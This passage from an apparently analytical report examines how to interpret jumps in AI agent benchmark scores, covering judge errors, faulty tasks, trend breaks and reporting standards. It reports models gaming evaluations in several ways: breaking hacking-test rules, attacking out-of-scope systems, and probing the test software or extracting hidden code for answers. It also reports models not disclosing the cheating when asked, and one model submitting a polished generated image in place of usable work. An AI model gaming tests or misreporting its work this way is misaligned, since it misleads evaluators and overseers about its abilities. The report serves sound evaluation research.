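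The judge matched the overall rate on older agents, but it could have done so by wrongly accepting about as many projects as it wrongly rejected. Newer models probably produce more work that looks finished but isn't usable, which would increase the wrong acceptances. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center believes that automated judges fail at this because they are weak at the same computer skills as the agents they grade.

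If the judge graded all 240 projects, it accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's, while the human evaluators accepted 15. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances were therefore wrong. Human evaluators could have detected an error this large by grading 50 projects chosen at random. At the actual acceptance rate, they would have found about three acceptable projects. If the judge's rate of 17.9% had been correct, they would have found three or fewer only about 1% of the time. The sample has to come from the newest model's projects because the judge looked accurate on the older agents.

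### Points gained without the ability

Average progress can rise because a model improves at steps that were never the main obstacle, as in the hypothetical series whose releases all pass the last step only 10% of the time. The pass rate at each step, among runs that reach it, shows where the improvement occurred.

A benchmark score sometimes rises because models improved at a skill the benchmark wasn't meant to test. OSWorld is meant to test whether agents can use graphical software, but Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks require only a terminal. On another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. A model that got better only at writing scripts could therefore gain points on almost half the benchmark.

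Automatic tests can also give full credit to work that isn't ready to use. METR (2025) looked at aspects of agents' code that such tests ignore, including formatting and general quality, and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do on real work.

Developers may train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, or reward it for meeting the wording of a rubric. Even a hidden test may not reveal this if it closely resembles what the model practised on. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the results on a million other 2006 flights that no agent had seen. On flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. For an agent benchmark, the closest equivalent to the 2007 flights would be new tasks, written after the model was trained,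 that differ somewhat from the old ones.

The answers to public benchmarks may also be in the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites this and errors in the reference answers as reasons to distrust coding benchmarks. Its most prominent example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026.

### Rule-breaking in tests

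AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. AISI used an automated monitor to search the runs for actions that broke these rules and found that all five models tested had attempted such actions. They looked for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the rate of these attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

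These rates count attempts that the monitor detected, including unsuccessful ones. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all capability results it publishes, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. But the same rate of attempts could distort scores more in future if stronger models succeed more often or are harder to catch.

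Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When AISI asked, the models' answers didn't consistently disclose the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated, so the estimate was of little use.

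| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than four doublings above the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting every cheating run as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Fixing the loopholes and repeating the tasks would give a better estimate than any of these scoring rules.

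Rule-breaking can affect record scores much more than averages. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and they produced the seven highest scores. Excluding all 10 runs cut the best improvement over the starting code by about half but barely changed the differences between the pairings' averages. Forecasters who use only the best result from each period should therefore examine the top runs especially closely.

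### Faulty tasks

Epoch AI has begun to audit other organisations' benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart, in its October 2026 batch it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an earlier audit of ten popular agent benchmarks, which found that seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks and seven had scoring that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. One benchmark used a language model as a judge, and it made mistakes on problems as simple as whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

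A shortcut adds no points until a model finds it, and can then add many at once. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, for example, found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Impossible tasks hold every model's score down until the designers repair them, and the resulting rise in scores can look like progress.

Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version, 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, but a forecaster who took older models' scores from version 2.0 and newer models' scores from version 2.1 would get a trend line that is too steep.

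To avoid this, forecasters can compare all the models on the 61 tasks that didn't change. They can also regrade saved runs if the fault was in the grading. If the instructions were wrong, the agents have to attempt the task again.

Faulty tasks can also make progress appear to stop. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, a rate Epoch AI says is similar to that of many other benchmarks. If an agent can't pass those tasks, its score will level off near 90% even if the agent keeps improving.

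### When the trend itself changes

A jump can pass all of these checks and still not be the start of a faster trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

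The drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is fairly well supported. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

There is less evidence for another acceleration after that. AISI has timed few experts on its six longest tasks. The two new models also solve nearly all of these tasks, so the results can't show where the models' success rates would start to fall. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

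Some breaks in a trend do last. Epoch AI found that its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. This break is more convincing because it began with a known change in method, and later models from more than one developer continued the faster rise.

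Forecasters should be careful about choosing the date of a break after they have seen the data, because a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. A fairer test is to extend the straight and bent lines and see which better predicts the scores of later releases. Epoch AI notes that its method of detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

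A recent jump in robotics shows how hard it can be to interpret a break from a trend. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Language models control robots by writing code, so Playground fitted a line relating robot ratings to coding scores for 13 models released before October. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above that line, or about nine times the expected odds, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points above it.

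The choice of coding benchmark doesn't explain the result. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly 400 to 550 points above the line on every coding benchmark that listed it, while earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of it. Adding a measure of general intelligence reduced the gap only to 362 points. But two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, stayed close to the line, so the jump isn't common to all recent models. Playground believes that developers are fine-tuning some models for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause. If so, the robots' improvement is real but is little evidence of faster progress at other kinds of work.

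Playground also estimates that the leading system's odds of beating a 2024 baseline doubled every five months for two years, and have doubled every five weeks since September. The faster rate depends heavily on two releases, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days and account for most of the recent rise. On a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model currently finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects that within a year the top system would finish about nine in ten at the recent pace, but only a quarter at the older pace.

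### The case against waiting

More releases would show whether a faster pace continues, but by then a warning may come too late. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled for the test, succeeded in every run they completed.

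If AISI had required three successful releases before raising the alarm, it would still have been waiting when it published these results in December 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for action the same month in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

How much evidence to require before taking precautions depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a real jump would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, precautions make sense once the probability of a real jump exceeds 10%. Suppose a forecaster initially gave a 20% chance to a true gap of six steps and an 80% chance to no gap. The six-step gap observed in ten runs per model is about four times as likely under the first possibility as under the second, which raises the probability of a real gap to about 50%. That is too low to establish a trend but high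 enough to justify precautions. The 50% depends on the initial 20%, and a smaller true gap would fit the result less well.

Waiting for more model releases may not show whether a rise is real. An automated judge that overrates one new model will probably overrate the next, so more releases could make a false trend look better established. Testers can rerun an old model, have people regrade a sample and read the highest-scoring runs right away. In the meantime, they can publish a warning about a single result, as long as they make clear that it is only one.

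### What to report before calling a shift a trend

Several sources recommend standards for reporting benchmark results. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail, including audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. AISI asks testers to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends comparing models statistically, analyzing their errors and giving reasons to believe that the benchmark measures the intended ability.

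For a claimed shift on a benchmark of long tasks, testers should report:

- the number of tasks and runs, with a confidence interval that doesn't treat steps within a run as independent
- the success rate, the progress score and the pass rate at each step, and which metric they chose in advance
- the scaffold, and the success rate at several budgets
- the result of at least one older model in the new setup
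- how closely any automated judge agrees with people on the newest model's work
- how many runs broke the rules, and how the result changes when those runs count as failures or are left out
- known faults in the tasks, and every model's score on the tasks without them
- what the old trend predicted for the new model, and how many later releases, from how many developers, have also beaten it
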